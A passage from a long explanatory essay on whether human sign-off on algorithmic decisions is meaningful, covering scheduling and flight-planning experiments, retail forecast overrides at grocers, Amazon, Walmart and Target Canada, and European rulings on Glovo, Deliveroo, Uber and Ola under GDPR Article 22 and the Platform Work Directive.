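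In slides based on an earlier version of this work, Imdahl reports that the method automated more than 70% of orders. Planners adjusted 5.9% of the remaining orders, and 47% of those adjustments were improvements. Out of 10,000 orders, planners would therefore review at most 3,000, change about 177 and improve about 83. That is one useful change for every 36 orders reviewed, even after the method removed the orders where a planner was least likely to help. Planners might understandably find it hard to stay attentive at that rate. These figures don't show what share of bad orders planners caught, because they leave out the bad orders that planners accepted.

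Predictions of this kind have a weakness if they rely on past behaviour. A planner who never changes orders for screws may agree with the software or may never have looked at the orders, and the log is the same in both cases. Once those orders go out automatically, the planner leaves no further record that the company could use to find out which it was.

### Does a familiar-looking schedule get less attention?

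Companies often propose letting the computer build the production schedule and having people repair it when a machine breaks down or an urgent job arrives. Those people then have to notice what is wrong with a schedule they didn't make. A familiar-looking schedule may get less scrutiny, since people tend to examine what looks odd.

Cegarra and Hoc's experiment on rescheduling, *The Role of Algorithm and Result Comprehensibility of Automated Scheduling on Complacency*, supports the opposite conclusion. It distinguished two kinds of comprehensibility. *Result comprehensibility* means that the schedule on the screen follows the conventions a scheduler expects. *Algorithm comprehensibility* means that the scheduler can understand how the computer arrived at the schedule, which can be hard because a complex algorithm hides some important constraints. Result comprehensibility limited complacency,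 but pursuing algorithm comprehensibility took schedulers more effort than it was worth.

A probable reason is that errors stand out against a familiar pattern. A scheduler used to seeing all the red pumps before the blue ones will easily spot a blue pump among the red. In an unfamiliar layout everything looks odd, so the scheduler either investigates everything or gives up.

Planners might still check a familiar-looking schedule less if they take its familiarity as a sign that the data are right. A schedule that assumes a two-week delivery looks normal even when the supplier now needs three weeks. The experiment's result supports using familiar layouts, but planners cannot use them to spot errors that leave the schedule's usual pattern unchanged.

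### Pilots who saw the computer's route first

The order in which people see things matters too. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had 30 airline pilots plan detours around bad weather on a computer. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten used each of three versions of the program:

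- **Sketching only:** the pilot drew a route on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- **Suggestion on request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestion:** the pilot had all these tools, but the computer displayed a suggested route from the start.

All the pilots trained on their version and then planned the same four flights in the same order. For the flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers chose weather to make the computer suggest a poor route. The program treated the forecast as certain and routed the aircraft east, between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged, when a detour to the west was better.

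| Version | First flight: chose the computer's route, which was reasonable | San Antonio: chose the poor eastern route | San Antonio: worked out different kinds of detour in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestion on request | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Four poor choices against one is weak evidence on its own. If the versions made no difference, a gap at least that large between two groups of ten would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The differences on the first flight are much harder to attribute to chance. The pilots also thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could follow how they reached their decisions.

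On the first flight, pilots who sketched drew the route one leg at a time. At one point they had to choose between staying north of a storm and turning towards the destination, and the zoomed-in map showed how close the turn would bring them to the storm. Many then asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and six of the ten chose a route further north. Most of the pilots with a computer-generated route saw on the national map that it avoided the storm and accepted it. All these routes were acceptable, but not questioning the forecast became a problem on the way to San Antonio.

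Nine of the ten pilots who accepted the poor automatic suggestion had worked out different kinds of detour in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several created the western route but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of the flight. They then returned to the computer's eastern route without questioning the weather around it. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. A company that judged reviewers by how many alternatives they opened would have rated this group the most careful.

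Six of the ten pilots rejected the bad suggestion, so their approval still had some effect. With so few pilots, the true detection rate could be from about 26% to 88%.

Making people plan by hand also has drawbacks. On another flight, four of the ten pilots who sketched chose a detour that used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots who could get computer suggestions, 19 chose the better side of the storm. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot sketched a detour that used 24% more fuel than the western route, and another chose the poor eastern route without a computer suggestion.

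Layton and colleagues therefore rejected the simple advice to automate less. They suggested that the computer display the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them, and warn pilots when a route passed too close to a developing storm. But they cautioned that pilots might consider only the options on the screen and miss a better one. In a factory, the software could similarly offer one schedule that protects delivery dates and another that reduces machine changeover time, but both would be wrong if they relied on the same outdated delivery time.

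Dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, have a job closer to that of a factory planner. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 of them. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* and concluded that an early suggestion from the computer can influence how people assess the situation and weigh the alternatives. This matters for sign-off because an approver nearly always sees the proposal first. A planner could reduce the effect by estimating the main quantities before opening the list, but couldn't do this for 400 orders.

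### What planners want from a better optimizer

Recent research on AI in production planning has looked more at what planners want than at which errors they catch. Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, gave a questionnaire to all 11 planners responsible for the German plants of a large multinational manufacturer. The planners use a simple program that proposes the order of jobs a few days ahead, and they have to correct its plans every day. The company intends to replace the program with a more advanced optimizer.

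The planners wanted help from AI, and they wanted to know the program's assumptions about the task, how it worked in general, how much of the range of possible plans it had searched, whether a plan was valid and how well it performed. Five of the 11 expected AI to threaten their own position in the medium term, but all of them thought it would help protect their site against competitors or relocation. These wishes come from one team and do not show how carefully the planners would read the explanations.

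The researchers had also built a program for another of the planners' tasks, rearranging production when a delivery will be late. Here, unlike with the daily job order, a computer can find the best possible schedule in acceptable time. But the schedule is best only if the program's assumptions are right, and Heider and colleagues warn that they are sometimes wrong because the company's databases are incomplete.

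More elaborate explanations do not necessarily lead to better checking. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares chat-based and graphical assistants for industrial tasks, cites earlier studies that associated both more elaborate explanations and harder tasks with stronger over-reliance. The planners studied by Fransoo and Wiers, however, relied on the software less when problems were complex. Experience may explain the difference. A planner with years in the same factory has another method to use when the computer's plan is hard to follow, but a newcomer may have only the computer's plan. If so, a hard problem could lead an experienced planner to ignore a good proposal and a newcomer to accept a bad one.

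The most useful explanations are probably those a planner can check against something outside the program. Heider and colleagues say that experts can usually verify quickly whether a strict constraint rules out a job, but that preferences and trade-offs are much harder to assess. A planner can check the statement "this plan assumes the motors arrive in two weeks" with a telephone call, but has no comparable way to check a score for how much each factor influenced the plan.

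The German planners now make corrections every day, which also keeps them in practice. If the new optimizer needs a correction only once a month, they will have much less reason to look for one. They answered the questionnaire before the optimizer was introduced, so we cannot predict from their answers whether they will keep looking.

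## Retail forecasts and stock orders: when leaving the computer's figure alone is right

Grocery planners accept nearly all of their software's proposals, whereas factory planners set aside many, even sound ones. A supermarket chain needs a sales forecast for every product in every store on every day, and its software turns the forecasts into orders. Planners can change any figure they disagree with. Researchers have compared their changes with what customers then bought, and the results suggest that many planners should intervene even less, although making so few changes could mean that nobody is checking.

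### Thirty million grocery forecasts

Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied a large European retailer that used forecasts from an AI company. They collected 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one store on one day, with data on the products, the weather and holidays. They used machine learning to find what led planners to change a forecast, and which changes brought it closer to actual sales.

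Planners changed roughly 5% of the forecasts, or about 1.5 million, and only half of the changes helped, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary by KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked. Small random changes to good forecasts would also improve about half of them. Khosrowabadi and colleagues concluded that, on average, planners did not make the forecasts more accurate.

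The average combines increases and cuts to forecasts, which differed in accuracy. Large increases were more common than large cuts, but they were often wrong and generally less accurate. Hoberg attributed the bad increases to optimism. Price, freshness and discounts also influenced which forecasts planners changed. For example, planners paid more attention to very expensive products, although a high price does not make a forecast wrong.

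Planners also tended to correct for weather and discounts that the software had already taken into account. Suppose a store usually sells 40 punnets of strawberries on a Saturday, and the software predicts 60 because sunshine is forecast. If a planner sees the weather report and adds another 20, the sunshine is counted twice, and the store orders 80 punnets, sells 60 and throws away 20.

Planners' changes were most likely to help when they drew on information the software did not have. KLU reports that the chance of improving the forecast rose to more than 70% when planners knew about a local event or something a competitor was doing.

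In a retail field experiment reported in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023) found that human changes complemented AI forecasts best when the forecasts were long-term and uncertainty was low. Changes were least likely to help with short-term forecasts under high uncertainty, yet planners probably feel the strongest need to step in when a week is uncertain. The finding is still compatible with the 70% figure, since a planner who knows that a fair is coming to town predicts demand with less uncertainty than the software does.

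The grocery data come from an ordinary year, so they cannot show how well planners would have corrected the forecasts in March 2020, when shoppers emptied the shelves at the start of the pandemic. They also measure accuracy, not profit. A planner who deliberately orders extra, because an empty shelf costs more than a few leftover tins, makes the forecast less accurate but may still help the store.

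### What a few good overrides are worth

An override is worth making when its chance of being right is greater than L ÷ (G + L), where G is the gain if it is right and L is the loss if it is wrong.

Suppose a planner changes 50 of 1,000 forecasts. In ten cases, the planner knows about a local event and orders more cold drinks. If the planner is right, the store earns an extra €40. If not, storing the unsold bottles costs €10. In the other 40 cases, the planner orders more strawberries because the sun is shining. A good guess earns €5 and a bad one wastes €15 of fruit. The amounts are invented, but the success rates of 70% for the events and 50% overall match the grocery study.

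| Reason for the override | Overrides | Helped | Hurt | Gained | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local event, more drinks | 10 | 7 | 3 | €280 | €30 | +€250 |
| Sunshine, more strawberries | 40 | 18 | 22 | €90 | €330 | −€240 |
| All | 50 | 25 | 25 | €370 | €360 | +€10 |

To come out ahead, the planner needs to be right only 20% of the time on the drinks but 75% of the time on the strawberries. The planner is right 45% of the time.

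A manager who saw only the total, €10 from 50 overrides, might reasonably ban overrides, but that would also lose the €250 gained from the local events. The best policy is to keep the ten overrides for local events and drop the other 40, which would cut the override rate from 5% to 1%. A manager who took a low rate as a sign of poor checking would then wrongly think the planner had become careless.

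### Car parts that merchants kept in the shops

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured how overrides affected profit at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software flagged parts for removal from particular stores. The merchants, who manage the product range, could overrule it and keep a part in stock.

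The experiment covered 4,397 parts. For each part, the company followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of the stores concerned and the merchant's decision in the rest. Because of this random assignment, the researchers could attribute differences in profit to the decisions rather than to the kind of store.

The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profits on parts with growing sales and reduced them on parts with steady or declining sales. The evidence for this difference is stronger than the evidence for the overall loss, because the difference was significant at the 1% level in all of the researchers' additional checks, while the overall loss was significant only at the 10% level in several of them.

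A likely explanation is that past sales are little help in predicting demand for a part for a recent car model. Few of those cars have broken down yet, so the part looks like a slow seller, but a merchant knows that the cars will age and need repairs. For a part that has sold for 15 years, the sales record already reflects most of what the merchant knows.

The experiment tested only one kind of override, keeping a part that the software recommended removing. Like raising a grocery forecast, this assumes that sales will be higher than predicted. Merchants might do better when they remove a part that the software would keep, just as grocery planners did better when they made large cuts to forecasts.

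### Store managers with reasons the software lacked

Some overrides look like mistakes only because the software has a narrower objective than the person. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) studied orders for 19,417 product-store combinations in five shops of a supermarket chain. Store managers consistently moved the computer's suggested orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones.

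If the software proposed a case of washing powder for Friday, the manager might take it on Wednesday, when staff had time to shelve it. By the software's measure this was worse, because the store held the stock two days longer. But that measure left out the cost of handling goods inside the store and the sales a store could gain by running out less often. The managers' changes depended on factors such as how large a case was compared with daily sales and how much shelf space the product had, so laziness or habit is an unlikely explanation. In an earlier version of the study (2007), the researchers wrote that store managers "add value".

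The researchers then turned the managers' behaviour into a rule for changing the computer's orders automatically. The rule did better than the managers, spreading the work more evenly over the week while the stores held about the same amount of stock. With such a rule, managers would have much less reason to override, and a falling override rate would be a sign that the software now included their corrections. Unifeeder missed this opportunity when ships' officers kept correcting the same overweight stacks and nobody fixed the planning program.

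Such a rule can capture only regular patterns. Friday is busy every week, but next month's street fair may not be in any past data, so store staff still need a way to report it.

### When accepting a wrong forecast is no mistake

A sales forecast can turn out wrong even though nobody could have known better, unlike a plan to stack containers above their weight limit, which is wrong from the start. If the software forecasts 20 loaves and customers want 28, the planner who accepted the figure may not have missed anything.

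If a company counts every inaccurate forecast as a bad proposal when it calculates a planner's detection rate, the rate will look very low, even though no planner could have caught most of them. A fairer count would include only the forecasts that somebody had the information to improve. For example, a chain could list the fairs, road closures and competitors' sales that its stores knew about in advance and check whether the stores' orders changed. If planners adjusted the orders for 15 out of 20 such events, their detection rate would be 75%, even if they left more than 99% of all forecasts alone.

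The grocery study shows that planners' changes were no better on average than the software's figures, but it could not measure how many useful changes planners missed among the 95% of forecasts they left alone.

If planners have stopped looking, the greatest danger is a rare, large error. In the strawberry example, where 20 wasted punnets cost €15, a typing mistake that turned an order for 60 punnets into 600 would waste €405 of fruit, about 1.6 times what the planner earned from all ten local events. A planner who never opens the list will miss it. Software can catch such errors without a person reading every order, by holding back any order above, say, five times normal sales. With that check in place, stores can leave routine orders alone.

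Planners also need to know what the forecast already includes, or they will keep adjusting for sunny weather that it already accounts for. KLU recommends more contact between retailers and AI companies for this reason. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* advises training planners to recognize when to intervene, such as when they know about a supplier's strike, and warns that AI's "black box" nature can make them overreact or underreact.

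### Amazon makes people justify overrides

Amazon's "vendor managers" used to decide how much of a product to buy, which warehouses to send it to and what to pay. In 2012 the company's leaders began to examine whether people needed to make these decisions, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*. Textbook machine-learning methods worked for perhaps 100 or 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, and customers bought many of them only occasionally. The developers tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what Amazon's staff had achieved.

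At first, vendor managers saw the predictions in their ordering software and decided for themselves. In 2015 the project became "hands off the wheel", and Amazon expected them to let the system do the work. Senior managers set high targets for the share of staff actions to be fully automated. They discouraged manual changes, some of which needed approval from a category manager, who was much more senior.

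In *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (Los Angeles Times, 2018), former and current employees described the same shift to Bloomberg. In the early days, a manager who heard from a brand about a coming marketing campaign could simply order more. Later, anyone who overrode the software had to justify doing so, and the push to automate made people reluctant to try.

Amazon had in effect reversed sign-off, so that orders went ahead without approval and anyone who wanted to change one needed a reason and sometimes permission. A requirement like this can filter out poor overrides. In the supermarket example, having to write a justification might stop 36 of the 40 strawberry overrides, because "it looks sunny" seems a weak reason on paper, and two of the ten for local events. The planner's expected net gain would then rise from €10 to €176. But if the pressure were so strong that only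 one override survived, for a local event, the gain would be €25. The requirement helps only if people with good information are still willing to override the forecast.

It is hard to tell which of these happened at Amazon. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Bloomberg that the software was "a better model", and the same article reports that staff were happy to hand over tedious work. Kwon also told Kantrowitz that managers lost much of their freedom to decide what to order for big holidays. Neither account gives error rates from before and after the change. The number of overrides would not show which happened either, because a company that sets targets for automatic decisions will get fewer overrides whether or not its forecasts improve.

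The business was so large that managers had little time to approve orders one at a time. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's first director of machine learning, said that a vendor manager once handled a few hundred products and now handled between 10,000 and 100,000, although an Amazon spokesperson said these numbers were only an example. Even with 10,000 products, spending one minute a week on each would take 167 hours a week.

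Vendor managers instead became more like auditors, as Kantrowitz describes in another excerpt, TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*. When the software made a mistake, they had to work out which input was wrong. At one point it produced no forecasts for some basic fashion products, including white socks. Herbrich ordered a review, which found 58,000 colour categories in the data, many of them misspellings or non-standard names. Once Amazon standardized the colours, the forecasts returned to normal. A manager who approved orders one by one might have entered a sensible number of white socks every week without discovering the cause.

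### Automatic corrections in 2025 and 2026

These accounts describe Amazon up to about 2019. Other retailers have since moved in a similar direction. Walmart (2025) announced that it was extending its American supply-chain technology to other countries, and that in Mexico its systems rerouted inventory before stores opened. PYMNTS's *Walmart Extends US Supply Chain Changes to Global Operations* reports that the company's "Self-Healing Inventory" system moves goods automatically when a surplus appears and has saved more than $55 million. This is Walmart's own figure, and it doesn't show how much of the saving came from removing human decisions rather than from spotting surpluses sooner.

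A Walmart executive told Supply Chain Dive that the company's systems can find and correct problems "without requiring constant manual intervention", for example by changing replenishment schedules when demand suddenly rises. The word "constant" implies that people may still step in sometimes. Their other job is to look at the network as a whole. CIO Dive (2026) reports that Walmart staff, who used to look at one site at a time, can now ask AI agents how the company is using its resources and how to fix bottlenecks. Employees' attention is better used on choosing between speed, cost and range of products than on the number of punnets in one store, and they are more likely to have an informed opinion on that choice.

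Companies that sell such systems expect people to do even less. The chief product officer of DataRobot, an AI company, told Fortune (2025) that AI agents could carry out complex tasks with minimal human involvement, with planners starting tasks in ordinary language and receiving analyses and warnings.

Some retailers still let staff change individual orders. At the Dutch supermarket chain Hoogvliet, staff adjust only 2% of the computer's order advice, according to a customer story on the website of Slimstock, which supplies the software. The company had expected more changes, especially early on, and took the figure as a sign that department managers trusted the system. That may be so, but a supplier is unlikely to publish a customer story about a chain whose managers had stopped checking the advice.

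### Target Canada: switching off replenishment to improve a score

Target, an American retailer, opened its first Canadian stores in March 2013 and filed for creditor protection there less than two years later. For *The Last Days of Target* (2016), Joe Castaldo of Canadian Business interviewed close to 30 former employees, who all asked to remain anonymous. Target declined to comment on specific issues. Castaldo describes two episodes in which the same kind of software was switched off, once for a good reason and once for a bad one.

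Target Canada's replenishment system needed the exact size of every product and shelf to work out when to refill a shelf. Young employees had entered details of about 75,000 products under great time pressure, and an internal team estimated that only about 30% of the information was accurate, compared with 98% to 99% in the United States. The problem was obvious when the first three stores opened, and the company's president had the system shut off. Staff walked the aisles and checked the shelves themselves. This was slow and led to other mistakes, but it made little sense to follow calculations based on wrong measurements.

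The second episode came to light in 2014. Head office often believed that products were in stock when the stores had none. A small group of employees discovered that some of the business analysts responsible for replenishment had been turning it off for individual products, which stopped the system from reporting those products as out of stock. Target judged these analysts by the percentage of their products in stock, and a low figure led to a call from a vice-president.

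The effect on the score could be large. Suppose an analyst has 100 products and 20 are missing from the shelves, for an in-stock rate of 80%. If the analyst switches off 15 of the missing products and the report leaves them out, the rate becomes 80 out of 85, or 94%. The warehouse gets no signal to send more of those 15 products, so their shelves stay empty.

One former employee said the analysts had gamed the system without really understanding the consequences. Two people involved in the discovery said human error may have played a part, since the software was new to everyone. If the first explanation is right, the analysts overrode the software for a reason unrelated to whether the store needed more stock, much as the ships' officers adjusted their rest hours to avoid questions from the company.

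Target Canada's new president ordered the function fully switched on, which revealed how low the in-stock percentages were. The company then built a tool that reported each time someone turned replenishment on or off and checked whether there was a legitimate reason, such as a seasonal product. For some products it took the controls away from the analysts. It also began checking data on entry, so a purchase order with a digit missing from the product code could not proceed until someone corrected it. Former employees said the stores were much better stocked by the second half of 2014, although several other improvements came at the same time.

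## Platform work: what courts and legislators count as real human review

Ride and delivery platforms use software to assign work. A driver or courier who loses income because of a bad decision by the software can take the company to court, so European judges and regulators have had to decide what counts as real human approval.

Most of these cases depend on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) breaks the article's main rule into four conditions: there is a decision, it is based solely on data processing, the processing is automated, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for the person. When all four are met, the person has a right not to be subject to the decision.

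A company may still automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorizes it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Human review can therefore come before a decision takes effect or after somebody complains. The cases on shift booking, ride allocation and dismissal differ in which kind of review was at issue.

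### Italy: booking shifts by score

Foodinho runs the delivery platform Glovo in Italy and had 18,684 riders when inspectors visited in 2019. Riders booked one-hour slots in an app. Each rider had an "excellence score" from 0 to 100, based on their last 50 orders, and those with higher scores saw the calendar earlier. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, gives the score's weights in its *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021).

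| What the score measured | Weight |
|---|---|
| Work in high-demand hours | 35% |
| Efficiency, such as accepting orders within 30 seconds and checking in on time | 35% |
| Customers' ratings | 15% |
| Number of orders delivered | 10% |
| Ratings from restaurants and shops | 5% |

A rider who never worked the busy hours but had full marks for everything else would score 65. Foodinho kept some slots for a second round of booking that ignored the score, but the Garante found that this did not substantially change how the system worked. A separate program, Jarvis, assigned orders based on the rider's location and vehicle and the pick-up and delivery addresses.

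Foodinho argued that the score was not solely automated, because people had chosen the weights. The Garante disagreed. Staff could also step in when a rider complained about a bad rating, but that affected only one of the many pieces of data in the system. The same reasoning would apply to a factory manager who sets a rule for firming orders automatically, because nobody approves the orders themselves.

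The Garante accepted that Foodinho needed automated processing to carry out its contracts with riders, so it did not require a person to approve each booking. Foodinho broke the rules by giving riders no proper way to get a person involved afterwards. The company pointed to its chat, email address and help desks, but the authority saw no evidence that these served to contest the software's decisions, or that riders knew they could use them for that. The Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million for this and other violations, according to its *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*. It also ordered the company to provide human intervention on request and to check regularly that the algorithms' results were accurate and fair.

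Deliveroo's system was simpler. Its roughly 8,000 Italian riders booked their shifts every Monday and could start booking at 11:00, 15:00 or 17:00. The Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021) records the company's explanation that the starting time depended on whether riders worked on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings and whether they turned up for the shifts they had booked. Cancelling beforehand did not count against a rider, but failing to log in after the shift had started did. Those criteria would not distinguish a rider who crashed on the way to work from one who overslept. The Garante fined Deliveroo €2.5 million, and Enforcement Tracker lists a lack of safeguards for automated decisions among the violations.

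### Amsterdam: who gets the ride, and at what price

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments in cases that a group of London drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company.

| Ruling | What the software did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, allocation and pay | Matched drivers with passengers, set fares in advance, averaged ratings | Uber had wrongly refused to give information |
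| Ola, allocation and pay | Gave drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, allocated rides | Ola had to give drivers information about its algorithms |
| Uber, dismissals | Flagged suspected fraud, after which staff closed accounts | Solely automated for three of four drivers |

In the two cases on allocation and pay, the drivers wanted to know how the software worked. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In 2021 a lower court had mostly turned the drivers down because they had not shown that the systems affected them significantly. The court ruled differently on Ola's automatic penalties and deductions for rides judged invalid, according to EU Law Analysis (2021).

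The appeal court granted most of the drivers' requests. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on all three judgments, reports that the court limited the right to this information to solely automated decisions with significant effects. Granting the requests therefore implies that it put much of the allocation and pricing software in that category. The companies had to disclose which factors the software considered and roughly how much each counted, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. They could not withhold everything as a trade secret.

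Neither judgment required a person to approve each match, which would be impractical while a passenger waits. Metikoš criticizes the narrow reading because it leaves out decisions that a person formally makes but an algorithm largely determines. That reading also gives companies a reason to add a nominal approver, because if a court accepts that a person made the decision, the driver loses the right to an explanation of the software's part in it.

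### Amsterdam: dismissals with two reviewers

Uber did have people review dismissals. Its fraud software applied dozens of rules to drivers' data and flagged suspects. WageIndicator's *March 2021* describes how two members of a risk team in Kraków then examined each case, and Uber closed the account only if both agreed. Under company protocols, they had to consider facts besides the software's output. On paper, this check was stricter than the two approvals of a hospital roster.

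The appeal court overturned the lower court's finding that this was human review (Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers, calls this the "Robo-Firing case"). It ruled that Uber had relied solely on automated processing for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how the staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports the court's conclusion that Uber had not shown the manual investigations to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

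The fourth driver had an interview before losing the account. Uber's statement about the interview was undisputed, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

Uber could not show that the two reviewers had read the files before approving the other dismissals, though the court did not establish that they hadn't. The ICO's test for an empty review in Britain was similar. Evidence of what the team changed would have helped Uber. If the software had flagged 1,000 drivers and the team had cleared 150 of them, with reasons, it would be hard to call the review symbolic.

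An interview is weaker evidence than that. It shows that somebody was involved, but the interviewer could have decided beforehand. The court considered whether a person took part in the decision, so we can't tell from its ruling how many innocent drivers the team cleared or wrongly dismissed.

In October 2023 the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

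### Suspensions with no reviewer at all

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824.99 million over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the AP found no human intervention when Uber temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, or when it temporarily or permanently blocked drivers over low customer ratings.

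Uber disputes part of this and said it would appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

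The 2023 dismissal ruling considered whether two reviewers in Kraków had any real influence. In the case that led to the fine, the AP found no human reviewer at all. A temporary block can also harm a driver before anyone reviews it, because a driver suspended for a week loses that week's income even if a person later restores the account.

### Four requirements, and a roster to try them on

Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, last revised in 2018, human involvement must be more than symbolic to count as meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

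The EU Court of Justice's ruling on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA supports a fourth requirement, that the reviewer must actually influence the outcome. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the court's test was whether the final decision, in that case on a loan, was decisively based on the automated one. If it was, the decision can count as automated even though a bank employee had the power to decide otherwise.

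The AP developed these ideas in guidance for companies. Its 2025 draft called for reviewers who have real authority to overrule the algorithm and do so when they should, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The final version, published in July 2025, also tells reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, as Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* notes.

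Suppose a delivery company's software proposes next week's roster for its 200 couriers. It cuts one courier from 30 hours to 8 for missing three shifts. The courier was in hospital and had emailed the depot. A manager approves the whole roster on Friday afternoon.

| Requirement | The manager's position | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change anyone's hours without asking | Yes |
| Competence | Knows how the software treats absences and when to make an exception | Yes |
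| Access to relevant data | Sees the missed shifts but not the email | No |
| Influence on the outcome | Has changed no roster in six months and kept no notes | Not shown |

At €12 an hour, the courier loses €264 a week. A court would probably consider that significant and treat the cut as solely automated, even though the manager's name is on the roster. Six months without a change would not prove that the manager had stopped checking, but without notes or other traces of a review, the company would have little evidence to show a judge.

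If the manager had called the courier on Friday and restored the hours, that would have been real human review for that courier. It would not cover the other 199 couriers, since the Amsterdam court judged Uber's drivers one by one. Spending three minutes on each of them would take about ten hours. It would be more workable for the software to list everyone whose hours fall by more than a quarter. With 12 such couriers, the manager could spend ten minutes on each and finish in two hours. Smaller cuts would then go unexamined, so couriers would still need somebody to complain to.

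The company might instead argue, as Foodinho did, that it needs automated rostering to carry out its contracts. It could then skip the Friday approval, but it would have to let couriers reach someone able to change their hours and make sure they knew about this option.

### The rules in December 2026

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, lets platforms allocate work by algorithm but requires them to employ enough people to oversee it. Those people need the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. Only a human, however, may restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review of such a decision, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

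Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A driver can normally enforce it against a private company only through those national laws, so the protection depends on how much of the directive the driver's country has enacted.

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, but only of "high-risk" systems. These include software that allocates tasks based on people's behaviour, which would probably cover a score like Foodinho's but not a program that plans the production of garden pumps. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of automation bias. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

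An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses, including employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that a decision overseen in line with Article 14 can still count as automated under Article 22, because the SCHUFA criterion depends on the whole process, not just on the formal powers of the person in charge.

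Elsewhere the law has become more permissive. Britain now allows most solely automated decisions by default, provided people can learn about them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and that a government minister can define what counts as meaningful. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal would make clear that a company may automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

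### Can a duty to keep a reviewer create a ritual?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests that they often cannot. If so, a legal duty to involve a person does little to stop bad decisions, while making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. It also gives the agency and the software's supplier someone else to blame. A rule against solely automated decisions is also weak because the easiest way to comply is to have somebody click "Approve".

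The law similarly requires ships' masters to approve cargo plans that they may be unable to check. Green would therefore require a government agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would be able to review both the justification and the evidence.

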